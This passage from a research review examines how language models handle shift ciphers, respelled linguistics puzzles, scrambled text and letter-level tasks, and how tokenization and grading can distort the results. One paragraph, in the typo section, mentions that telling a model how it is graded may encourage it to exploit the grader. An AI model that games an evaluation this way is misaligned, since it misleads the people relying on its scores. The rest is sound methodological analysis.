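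All three estimates are proxies, because GPT-4's training data are secret. In *Embers of Autoregression*, the first version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted the shifts by searching C4 for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13". They checked the results by hand and discarded irrelevant ones, such as a gene named ROT2. Searching for encoded words didn't work, because too many of them appear for other reasons. "Stop" moved back one place is "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The counts therefore cover documents that mention a shift, whether or not they contain an example from which a model could learn it.

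*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct measurement. It gives small Gemma and Llama models random strings and asks which shift produced them. Random strings fit every shift equally well, so any consistent preference for one shift must come from the model.

To vary output probability, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the result:

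- Likely: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Less likely: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Unlikely: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

### Why a fixed rule should show no gap

Bayes' rule splits the probability of a decoded message into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor is the probability that this message would produce this encoded text. The second is the probability of the message itself, regardless of the encoded text. In rot-13, every message has exactly one encoded form, so the first factor is 1 for the right message and 0 for all the others, which rules them out however natural they sound. A solver that applied the rule exactly would therefore decode shuffled words as accurately as news text.

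A trained model only approximates the first factor. Suppose a sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl", and rot-13 encodes "owl" as "bjy". A model that has learned the rule well might give "bjy" a probability of 0.95 as the code for "owl" and 0.01 as the code for "own", whose correct code is "bja". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence, the odds favor "own" by (0.01 × 1,000) / 0.95, or about 10.5 to 1. An error of one percentage point in the rule therefore gives the wrong word a probability of 91%. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did write "own" when it decoded this sentence.

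Rare shifts should be harder for the same reason. A model with less practice on a shift estimates the first factor less accurately, so the second factor has more influence. In the extreme case, the model would write fluent text unrelated to the message.

### Results by shift and by sentence

McCoy and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on all 25 shifts, using the likely sentences. The prompt specified the shift and included one worked example, but no request for intermediate steps.

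| Shift | Use online | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common in explanations of ciphers | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 2% |
| 3 | Common, because Julius Caesar used it | 76% |
| 12 | Less than a hundredth as common as 13 | Under 3% |
| 13 | The most common | 51% |

GPT-4 scored under 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the sentences at a shift of 13 and none at any other. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, but its accuracy still jumped at 13.

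Difficulty can't explain these scores, because a shift of 2 requires more counting than a shift of 1 and less than a shift of 3. Frequency explains the pattern much better, but not completely. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix than C4 of forum posts, which tend to use 13, and tutorials, which tend to use 1 and 3.

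Accuracy also depended on how probable the output was. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one word of a likely sentence with an odd word, as in the "owl" example. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was correct.

Errors on rare shifts were much larger. At a shift of 10, GPT-4's wrong answers averaged 68.4 edits from the correct message, compared with 3.4 at a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian argument predicts this kind of error, but some mistakes had another source. At a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "this decision" into "this decryption", apparently because the prompt was about ciphers.

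Input probability had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference. The researchers had expected the weaker effect because a model can often apply a rule to new inputs, whereas output probability matters whenever the model is unsure of the answer.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just answered wrongly, including five messages with a shift of 10. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard), it gave all 15 a rating of 1.

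The study had no human participants, so it can't show that these patterns are unique to models. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also correct "owl" to "own", but that their accuracy would vary less across shifts.

### Writing out the steps

Models that answer without intermediate steps might score low only because they can't write out their work. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B to decode one letter per line before giving the answer. Their test words all had seven letters and two tokens, and ranged from common words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw".

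GPT-4's accuracy was zero at most shifts without the steps and averaged 32% with them. It was nearly perfect when the same problem used numbers instead of letters, with 5, 6, 13, 11 in place of "fgnl". So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, and the difficulty came from working with letters. It had similar trouble with shuffled alphabets, where it did much better when it could use code to turn letters into positions.

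The researchers compared the scores with the patterns that different methods would produce. Exact use of the rule would give 100% everywhere. Pure memory would give high scores only at common shifts. A solver that makes occasional slips while counting would get worse as the count grows, but a count of 25 back is the same as 1 forward, so the shortest route for a shift of n is min(n, 26 − n) places. If each place counted has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word is

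0.99^(7 × min(n, 26 − n))

This is 93% at shifts of 1 and 25, 43% at 12, and 40% at 13, which should be the hardest shift of all.

GPT-4's accuracy fell toward the middle shifts and recovered at the largest ones, as the counting model predicts, but it jumped at a shift of 13. In a regression, the shift's frequency, the number of places to count and the probability of the answer each had a separate effect. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memory, a bias toward likely text and an error-prone form of real reasoning.

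GPT-4's written steps show where the jump comes from. For 100 words of each kind, the researchers checked whether the letters in those steps spelled the right word and whether the final answer was right.

| Shift and words | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
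| 13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 answered correctly for 70 likely words and 26 unlikely ones, but its steps were correct for only 16 of each. Most of the correct answers came after faulty steps, which suggests that GPT-4 could also go straight from the encoded word to the answer. Its steps were better at a shift of 4, but with unlikely words it gave a wrong answer after 14 correct sets of steps and a right answer after only one incorrect set.

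The steps still helped. When GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell back to roughly the level without steps. A set of steps counts as wrong if even one of its seven letters is wrong, so faulty steps could contain most of the correct letters and make the word easy to guess.

Besides being common, a shift of 13 gives the same letter whether you move forward or back. GPT-4 sometimes went the wrong way at other shifts, but that error does no harm at 13. This symmetry can't explain the jump, because it would have made the written steps more accurate, and they were right only 16% of the time.

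### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, had extra training in writing long chains of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1. On shift ciphers, o1 was much more accurate than the older models, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely.

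o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on the most likely sentences, but better with 13 on less likely ones. It also used far more reasoning tokens for the rarer shift, 12, even where accuracy was almost the same. A comparison of common and rare keys can thus miss a difference when the messages are too easy, and a model can make up for a rare key by reasoning for longer.

Later results confirm that rare shifts have become much less of an obstacle. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested several models on the likely words from Prabhakar and colleagues' set, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a simple request to reason step by step, the averages were:

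| Model | Accuracy over all shifts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 80% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 94% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98% |

The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 98%, so it can't have failed badly at more than one shift. But the test left out unlikely words, which had given o1 trouble. Exact-match scoring can also be fragile. Under another prompting method, o3-mini's score at high effort dropped to 25%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

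In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested several models on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. Only GPT-4o had much success.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
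| Encoding nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The advantage of the common shift disappeared when GPT-4o decoded nonsense. Musawi and Lu think the model may have memorized the encoded forms of some English words. Another explanation, from the Bayesian argument, is that a model can correct a mistake in an English word by guessing but can't do this with nonsense. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. Decoding and encoding aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o wrote out its letter mappings only when decoding.

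In another condition, GPT-4o had to write a complete lookup table before its answer. Every valid table it produced was correct, but it got 10% of the English texts right at a shift of 6, averaged over encoding and decoding, compared with 80% at a shift of 3. As with the reordered alphabets, a model could have the right key in its context and still fail to use it.

Two other benchmarks give similar evidence. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models decrypt structured text better than less predictable text, and attributes this to their reliance on likely wording. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a rarer cipher that reverses the alphabet so that a becomes z. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did even better, so a model can handle an uncommon key without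 long chains of thought.

### Codes that can and can't be undone

Even a rare shift appears somewhere online, so a model's success with it may reflect some training on it. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead used random codes, which are very unlikely to appear in a model's training data. It replaced whole tokens, mostly words or parts of words, in ordinary tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The prompt contained solved examples in the same code but no key.

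In the reversible version, each replaced token always has the same substitute, so "love" might become "today" every time. In the irreversible version, each occurrence gets a new random substitute, so "love" might become "today" in one review and "apple" in the next. Both versions replace the same tokens and differ only in whether the substitutions follow a pattern the model can learn, so the gap in accuracy measures how much that pattern helps.

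Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the reversible code and 64.7% under the irreversible code, where there was nothing to decipher. Most of its success therefore came from the words left intact, and only the remaining 7.6 points depend on the code's consistency. Without the irreversible version as a baseline, the 72.3% score could be mistaken for successful deciphering. The imaginary model that ignores a mutated key serves as a similar baseline.

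The table shows the gap in percentage points with 20 solved examples. A positive number means the model did better with the reversible code.

| Task | Share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Choosing the best ending for a text | 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
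| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

On the Amazon reviews, Llama's gap grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version under both codes, but the gap between the codes stayed about the same. Fang and colleagues caution that a small gap doesn't prove that learning from examples is weak, because the code makes the whole task harder.

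The gap shows that the models learned something from the examples, but not necessarily the code. If "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, a model can learn to associate it with a positive answer without working out that it stands for "love". The researchers made this easier by choosing examples that contained the replaced tokens from the test review. This shortcut is less useful for choosing an ending or interpreting a pronoun, and the gaps on those tasks were mostly close to zero. But fewer tokens changed in those tasks too, so the models had less to gain from learning the code. Qwen2.5's gap of 9.5 points is also hard to explain by the shortcut alone.

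The researchers also looked for signs of decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. At points where an original word would have come next, they read the model's provisional predictions from its intermediate layers. As the text in the reversible code continued, the substitute came to rank above the original word, while the irreversible code produced no such trend. This fits the idea that the model was learning the code, but models also tend to predict words that have appeared often in the prompt, which could explain some of the effect.

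## Scrambled and replaced spelling, and the part played by tokens

Ciphers and reordered alphabets are puzzles about letters. Researchers have also altered the spelling of ordinary questions, where letters matter only because they form words. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret in the respelled questions, because the new spelling can disguise a language the model was trained on, destroy part of the question or change how the words are split into tokens.

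### Linguistics puzzles in a new spelling

In a linguistics olympiad, school students see a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and use it to translate new phrases. A language model has often already learned the language from its training data, so it can translate a Welsh sentence, for instance, without working anything out from the phrases given.

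In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to block this shortcut by respelling the foreign words in 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. They replaced letters of the foreign language with other letters from the same language, in up to six different ways per problem, and called the language "Language X". They left the English translations unchanged.

Swapping letters carelessly would make some problems unsolvable. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" takes its vowel from the word before it, so "ev" (house) gives "evsiz" and "tuz" (salt) gives "tuzsuz". Words whose last vowel is e or i take -siz, and words whose last vowel is o or u take -suz. Swapping e with o and i with u preserves this pattern, turning "evsiz" into "ovsuz" and "tuzsuz" into "tizsiz". Swapping only e and o would give "ovsiz", which splits the natural pairs and hides the pattern.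 The researchers wrote separate rules for each problem and kept any loanwords that help solvers get started. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the problems.

The researchers tested 15 model configurations, the newest from 2025. The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the respelled ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Its average fell to 29% when only its worst result among the respellings of each problem counted. Taking the worst of several attempts lowers any score that varies by chance, so the 29% reflects inconsistency as well as difficulty. Extended reasoning helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the respelled problems with it and 30% without it.

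All these scores count only exact matches. Edit distance would give too much credit for some errors. For example, the correct translation of "your iguana" (with a plural "your") into Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, is "kahmanama". Claude Opus 4.1 wrote "kahmana", which is only two letters short but uses the wrong possessive in the wrong place. The prompt already contained "kahma", the word for iguana, so most of the matching letters required no reasoning.

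### What the new spelling takes away

Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems to see how much a model could answer from knowledge alone. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. This baseline serves the same purpose as the irreversible code in the previous section.

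Memorized answers can't explain the whole drop. The researchers obtained five problems from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online, so the models can't have seen the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still fell from 25% to 15% when the problems were respelled, and three other models' scores fell by 2 to 7 points. Five problems are too few for a precise estimate.

A strange spelling may also make a problem harder for someone who never knew the language. In a randomized trial, 172 English speakers each received one of six easy problems, half of them in a new spelling. They averaged 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. Guessing would have given about 9%, so the margin above chance fell by almost half, although the statistical evidence for this drop is borderline.

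Models lost more than people on the same six problems, by 8.6 points according to one average in the paper and 12.8 according to another. The reasoning models lost 5.8, about the same as people. Some of the drop on the full benchmark may therefore come from the text's odd appearance rather than lost knowledge.

### Letters, words and sentences in random order

Khouja and colleagues chose their respellings to keep all the information needed for the solution. Random shuffling is easier to apply to any set of questions, but it may lose some of that information.

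A well-known claim, popularly called typoglycemia, is that readers can understand words with scrambled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole words and sentences and tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the accuracy of two of them on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

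| What changed | GPT-4o, mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | GPT-4o, everyday knowledge | Llama 3.1 70B, everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.8% | 97.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| Inner letters of each word shuffled | 89.8% | 88.0% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| All letters of each word shuffled | 82.7% | 51.3% | 56.7% | 39.8% |
| Letters of each word reversed | 68.3% | 3.6% | 65.1% | 28.7% |
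| Words of each sentence shuffled | 56.3% | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| Sentences shuffled | 82.8% | 89.3% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The rows differ in more than their distance from the training data. Shuffling the words of a mathematics problem can make it impossible to solve. If Julie earns $20 per lawn and $15 per dog, a random word order may not show which rate goes with which job. GPT-4o's fall to 56.3% therefore reflects damage to the problems as well as any weakness in the model. Shuffling the sentences did little to the everyday questions, which are often only a sentence or two long.

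Reversing each word loses no information, because a reader can reverse it again. Llama still did worse with reversed words than with fully shuffled ones on both sets of questions. A shuffle leaves many short words intact by chance (a two-letter word comes out unchanged half the time), whereas a reversal changes nearly all of them. GPT-4o did better with reversed words than with fully shuffled ones on the everyday questions, perhaps because it was better at undoing a fixed rule.

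Yu and colleagues also asked the models to restore the scrambled mathematics problems without solving them. GPT-4o scored 95.3% for restoring the reversed text but solved only 68.3% of those problems. One misread word can make a solution wrong even when the restoration score is high. GPT-4o may also have answered without first restoring the text.

On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the scrambling hardly affected GPT-4o. It scored 91.3% on the original text and 92.7% when every word was spelled backwards. Yu and colleagues suggest that it picked up useful fragments of the scrambled text through statistical associations. With 1,200 questions, a difference this small could be chance. A more important problem is that there is no baseline score for GPT-4o without the passage. It may have known many of the answers already, in which case scrambling the passage would hardly lower its score.

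*Unnatural Error Correction*, the 2023 study in which GPT-4 restored scrambled sentences almost flawlessly, had included such a baseline. The researchers used recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorized, and compared accuracy with three versions of the supporting passage: the original, one with scrambled words, and one with random letters in place of the real ones. They then calculated the share of the passage's benefit that survived the scrambling:

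(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters)

GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the benefit even when every word was fully scrambled. On mathematics problems with scrambled words but intact numbers, its score fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. In one published answer, GPT-4 first rewrote the question in normal spelling.

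This ability may come from seeing misspelled text in training. The researchers also gave Llama 2 13B extra training on Wikipedia text with some of the words scrambled, and it then restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon 180B, a model about 14 times its size. Extra training on swaps of neighboring letters, a milder and more natural kind of error, worked about as well when the test words kept their first and last letters. Web text contains plenty of typos, so a scrambled word may be closer to a commercial model's training data than it looks.

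### A score that rose with the number of typos

In one experiment, adding typos to the prompt seemed to improve a model's accuracy. *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up*, a 2026 post, describes a test of Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The researchers added humanlike typos at rates of up to 16%. Most models coped well up to about 3%, the rate at which people make typos. At 16%, accuracy had dropped by 9% for the larger Claude Opus but risen by 22% for the smaller Claude Haiku.

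The researchers first guessed that harder text made Haiku work harder, much as difficult fonts reportedly help students remember what they read. But Haiku's answers became shorter rather than longer. The effect appeared in two versions of Haiku but not in small models from other companies. It was also absent on two other tests, where typos lowered Haiku's accuracy as expected.

Haiku's accuracy rose with the typo rate because of the grading program. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program checked only the last. As typos increased, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program missed fewer correct solutions. When the researchers checked every block, accuracy no longer rose with the typo rate. They report that changes to the grading program alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%.

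The same thing can happen in any experiment with a shift level, because a measured score is a product of two quantities:

measured accuracy = share of correct answers × share of correct answers that the grader recognizes

Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks at every typo rate, and the grader recognizes all correct answers with one code block but only half of those with several. If the share of answers with one block rises from 20% to 60%, measured accuracy rises from 36% to 48% with no change in the model's ability. The opposite shift in format would produce a false decline. This matters for letter puzzles too, since a strange prompt may lead a model to add an explanation, quote the key again or run out of space before it answers.

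A researcher can check for this by counting unreadable answers at each shift level and grading some responses by hand. Telling the model exactly how to format its answer also helps, but the post warns that describing the grader may reveal that the prompt is a test or encourage the model to exploit the grader.

### Common words can be harder than random strings

Even with perfect grading, a drop in scores could be caused by how the text is divided into tokens. Language models usually read tokens, and common letter sequences get tokens of their own. A common word may be a single token, while a misspelled version may need three or four. In *Mind Scramble*, shuffling the inner letters of each word made GPT-3.5's prompts 46.5% longer in tokens, although they contained the same letters.

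Tokens also make it harder to work with letters. A model that receives "little" as one token gets a single identification number for the word, which doesn't show that the third letter is t. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests how models handle this with tasks such as spelling a word or inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing its letters. Most of the models seemed able to spell their tokens but couldn't use those spellings well to change text. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) extended the tasks to more languages. In some languages models had trouble with whole words, and in others they had no trouble at all, so results from English letter puzzles may not carry over.

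*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the role of tokens more directly by comparing two families of models trained on roughly the same amount of text. The subword models read ordinary tokens, which averaged about four and a half letters each. The byte-level models read one byte at a time, and in English text a byte is a single letter, space or punctuation mark. Both families were tested on CUTE after further training that included similar tasks. One task was to add an l after every t in "little", which gives "litltlle". Other tasks applied the same operations to random strings.

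The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest subword models, which have 200 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

| Letter task | 200M, real words | 200M, random strings | 3B, real words | 3B, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 51.7% | 99.1% | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| Insert | 17.3% | 79.4% | 31.5% | 95.1% |
| Delete | 24.1% | 95.4% | 41.1% | 99.0% |
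| Swap | 4.0% | 59.3% | 18.0% | 89.5% |
| Substitute | 17.2% | 80.6% | 32.0% | 94.8% |

Byte-level models of every size scored at least 99% on each of these tasks. On substitution, the smallest model scored 99.5% with real words and 100% with random strings.

The subword models had no trouble with the operations themselves. The smallest one scored 98.1%, the same as its byte-level counterpart, when the task was to replace whole words in a sentence instead of letters in a word. It struggled only with letters, and most with those in the most familiar strings.

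A random string is easier because it rarely matches a long entry in the token vocabulary. It breaks into short tokens, many of them single letters, so the model can work with letters it receives directly. Length may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues' example of a random string, "bdj", has only three letters.

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) measured how much information a small model holds about the letters in its tokens. They trained a second program to take the list of numbers that represents a token in the model and predict whether the token contains a given letter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters, but 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

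Models seem to learn much of this spelling indirectly. For example, "dreaming" and "walking" play similar roles in sentences, which is a clue that they share some letters. Sato and Sasano removed such clues by replacing every token in the training text with a fixed random string. Sentence structure stayed the same, but spelling was no longer connected to meaning. Average accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%, close to chance.

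### Tokens and distance from the training data

These results weaken the usual reading of a low score as a sign that the input is far from the training data. "Little" is a very common word, and the subword models had practiced similar tasks, yet the smallest of them failed more than 80% of the substitutions in real words. Its accuracy improved as the strings became less familiar.

Smaller tokens help with tasks about letters but can make it harder for a model to recognize what a word means. A model learns the meaning of "little" from many examples of the same token, and scrambling the word replaces that token with a sequence the model has rarely seen. The size of this distribution shift depends on the token vocabulary as well as on how many letters moved. Two misspellings that each move one letter can produce very different tokens.

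Tokenization doesn't explain every result. Messages encoded with shifts of 12 and 13 should break into tokens in similar ways, so the frequency of the key better explains GPT-4's advantage at 13. Stronger models can also work around tokenization by writing a word out letter by letter, which may be how o3-mini decoded nearly all the two-token words in the shift-cipher test.

The two explanations are harder to separate in the linguistics puzzles. Khouja and colleagues found the largest drops in widely spoken languages, including 59 points each on a Japanese and a Finnish problem. They attribute this to lost knowledge, since models know these languages best. But token vocabularies also tend to fit widely used languages best, so a new spelling breaks up a larger number of useful tokens in those languages.

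The researchers tested the role of tokens with Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model from 2024. They put dashes between the letters of the foreign words, or forced the model to read each letter as a separate token.

| How the model read the foreign words | Original spelling | New spelling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
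| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

Separating the letters with dashes didn't improve either score, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone don't explain the drop. The last column makes that conclusion less secure, because it shows that the dashes removed most of the drop. They did so by lowering the score for the original spelling, as one would expect if its advantage depended on familiar tokens. But a model's knowledge of Finnish is also tied to Finnish tokens, so the dashes may have cut off that knowledge too.

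The experiment is weak evidence for either side, because Aya solved fewer than one problem in ten. With the letters separated, the researchers also couldn't process about 290 of the 10,765 answers, up from 32, which may have lowered those scores slightly.

### Designs that reduce the problem

The simplest precaution is to put spaces between letters, as in the letter-string analogies. Each letter then usually becomes its own token, whether or not the string is familiar. Spacing suits puzzles about letters better than questions about meaning, where it makes even the original text unusual. The best comparison tests strings with and without spaces at every shift level, as in the Aya experiment, but uses a model that can solve more of the problems. If accuracy falls by the same amount in both formats, changes in tokenization probably aren't the main cause.

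When spaces aren't suitable, the experimenter can choose strings with equal numbers of tokens. Prabhakar and colleagues did this for the original words in their cipher test, but the encoded versions can still split into tokens differently, so both need checking. The experimenter can also replace whole tokens, as in the reversible and irreversible codes, which keeps the token boundaries in place. Replacing letters with numbers is also possible, but it may turn an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one.

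A byte-level model is a further control. If its accuracy also falls as the spelling becomes stranger, the division into subword tokens can't be the reason. The models that Wang and colleagues trained are imperfect for this purpose, because the byte-level ones took about four times as many steps to read the same text and so did more computation. They also scored close to 100% on both familiar and random strings, so their scores can't show an effect of unfamiliarity. A useful version of this test would need harder puzzles, with rules that neither kind of model had practiced.

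## Letter rotations learned from scratch, and chains of string functions

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on letter strings, using a system they call DataAlchemy. They concluded that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" that fails outside the training distribution. Other researchers have taught models single string functions and then tested them on chains of functions, with more mixed results.

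The basic DataAlchemy model is a miniature GPT-2 with four layers and about 68,000 parameters that represents each token with 32 numbers. It learns two operations on four-letter strings. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later, as in the ROT13 cipher, and "move" puts the first letter at the end. Each problem names two operations. The model writes the result of the first as its chain of thought, and then writes the answer.

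The order of the two operations makes no difference to the answer, as a longer word shows:

| Operations on APPLE | Written step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then move | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Move, then rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |

Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on "rotate, then move" and tested it on "move, then rotate". It got every answer right but every written step wrong, and the same happened when they swapped the two orders. They call such reasoning unfaithful, but the model's steps did lead to its answers, only in the wrong order. For example, rotating the letters of APPLE gives NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end then gives CCYRN, which is also the result of moving first and rotating second. The model's training problems had also named the same two operations in the same order every time, so it had never needed to use the names.

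The researchers then added an operation that reverses the string, because the result depends on whether the reversal comes first or second. Reversing APPLE and then moving the first letter to the end gives LPPAE, while moving the letter before reversing gives AELPP. A model trained on one order scored 0% on both the steps and the answers when tested on the other.

### Four levels of novelty

The main experiment has four shift levels, which differ in the model's training data. The test problem is always "rotate, then rotate". Exact match and edit distance score the whole response, including the written step.

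| Level | Operations in training | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0 |
| New combination | Move–move, rotate–move, move–rotate | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly new | Rotate–move | 0% | 0.17 |
| Entirely new | Move–move | 0% | 0.30 |

At the second level, the model always got the written step right but almost always got the answer wrong. In one published example, it correctly rotated AAAD to NNNQ. It then moved the first letter to the end and answered NNQN, when it should have rotated again to get back AAAD. This mistake gives the right answer only for strings such as ANAN, in which each letter is 13 places from its neighbors. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, or 0.006%, are like this, so the model's score of 0.01% is about what it would get by coincidence.

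Only edit distance suggests a gradual decline, but when measured over the whole response it is a poor indicator of accuracy. It was 0.13 for the new combination, where nearly every answer was wrong, and 0.17 in the test with exchanged orders, where every answer was right. For the answers alone, the distances were 0.48 and 0, respectively.

The third level is also less distinct than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues define it as a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar operations, but the model in this experiment had already learned to rotate and had only seen one combination instead of three.

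At the last level, the model has been trained only on moving letters, and nothing in its training data shows what "rotate" means, so the word is an arbitrary symbol to it. No learner could solve these problems except by luck, so a score of 0% doesn't measure how well the model reasons.

The second level is a much fairer test, and its result is the best evidence for the researchers' view. The model had seen each operation in both positions, so it could in principle have learned what each name meant and applied the operations one by one, but it didn't. However, three combinations are few enough to learn as three separate routines. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which models trained from scratch solved many unseen combinations, and others in which more data and larger models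 helped, given enough variety in training. The failure in DataAlchemy may therefore be specific to training with so little variety.

### New letters, lengths and noise

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on strings from the first half of the alphabet, A to M, and tested it on N to Z. Exact match was 0%. One test was to rotate NNNO twice. The correct response is AAAB, then NNNO, but the model wrote RVQS, then EIDF. The second step is a correct rotation of the first, since R becomes E, V becomes I, and so on. This fits what such a model would see in training, where the first rotation always turns letters from A–M into letters from N–Z and the second turns them back. It would therefore have learned to rotate N only in the second step.

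Exact match also fell to 0% when the strings contained only familiar letters in new arrangements. This failure is more serious because the training data showed what to do with each letter.

A model that trained on four-letter strings scored 0% at lengths of two, three, five and six. Its responses were further off when the length differed more, with edit distances of 0.38, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.33 respectively. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it answered with four, TYYV instead of TYYDV. Zhao and colleagues improved the results by grouping the training text into blocks, which exposed the model to a range of lengths. Models trained on two operations likewise couldn't carry out one or three.

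In the noise tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt at rates from 5% to 30%. Accuracy fell smoothly as the noise increased, and insertions usually reduced it the most. Only noise in the letters and the names of the operations had much effect.

Some of this noise changes the problem itself. Deleting one of the two operations leaves a one-step problem, which these models can't solve anyway, and nobody can recover a replaced letter. As with the scrambled mathematics questions, the smooth decline comes from both unfamiliar prompts and lost information.

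### Repair with very few examples

The models recovered quickly once trained on some examples of the new problem. Zhao and colleagues continued training with a small share of unseen combinations, and about 0.00015 was generally enough. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it comes to about 70 examples.

The researchers describe this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution without fixing the lack of abstract reasoning. Yet memorizing 70 examples would cover almost none of the 456,976 possible strings. To answer the rest correctly, the model had to generalize from those examples, probably by reusing what it had already learned about rotating and moving. The quick repair suggests that it had already learned much of what the new combination required but did not routinely put the parts together.

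Adding examples quickly restored accuracy on new arrangements of letters only when the examples resembled the test strings. When they differed from the test strings by three edits, accuracy leveled off early.

### What the theorems prove

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a bound on the error that a model makes on test problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

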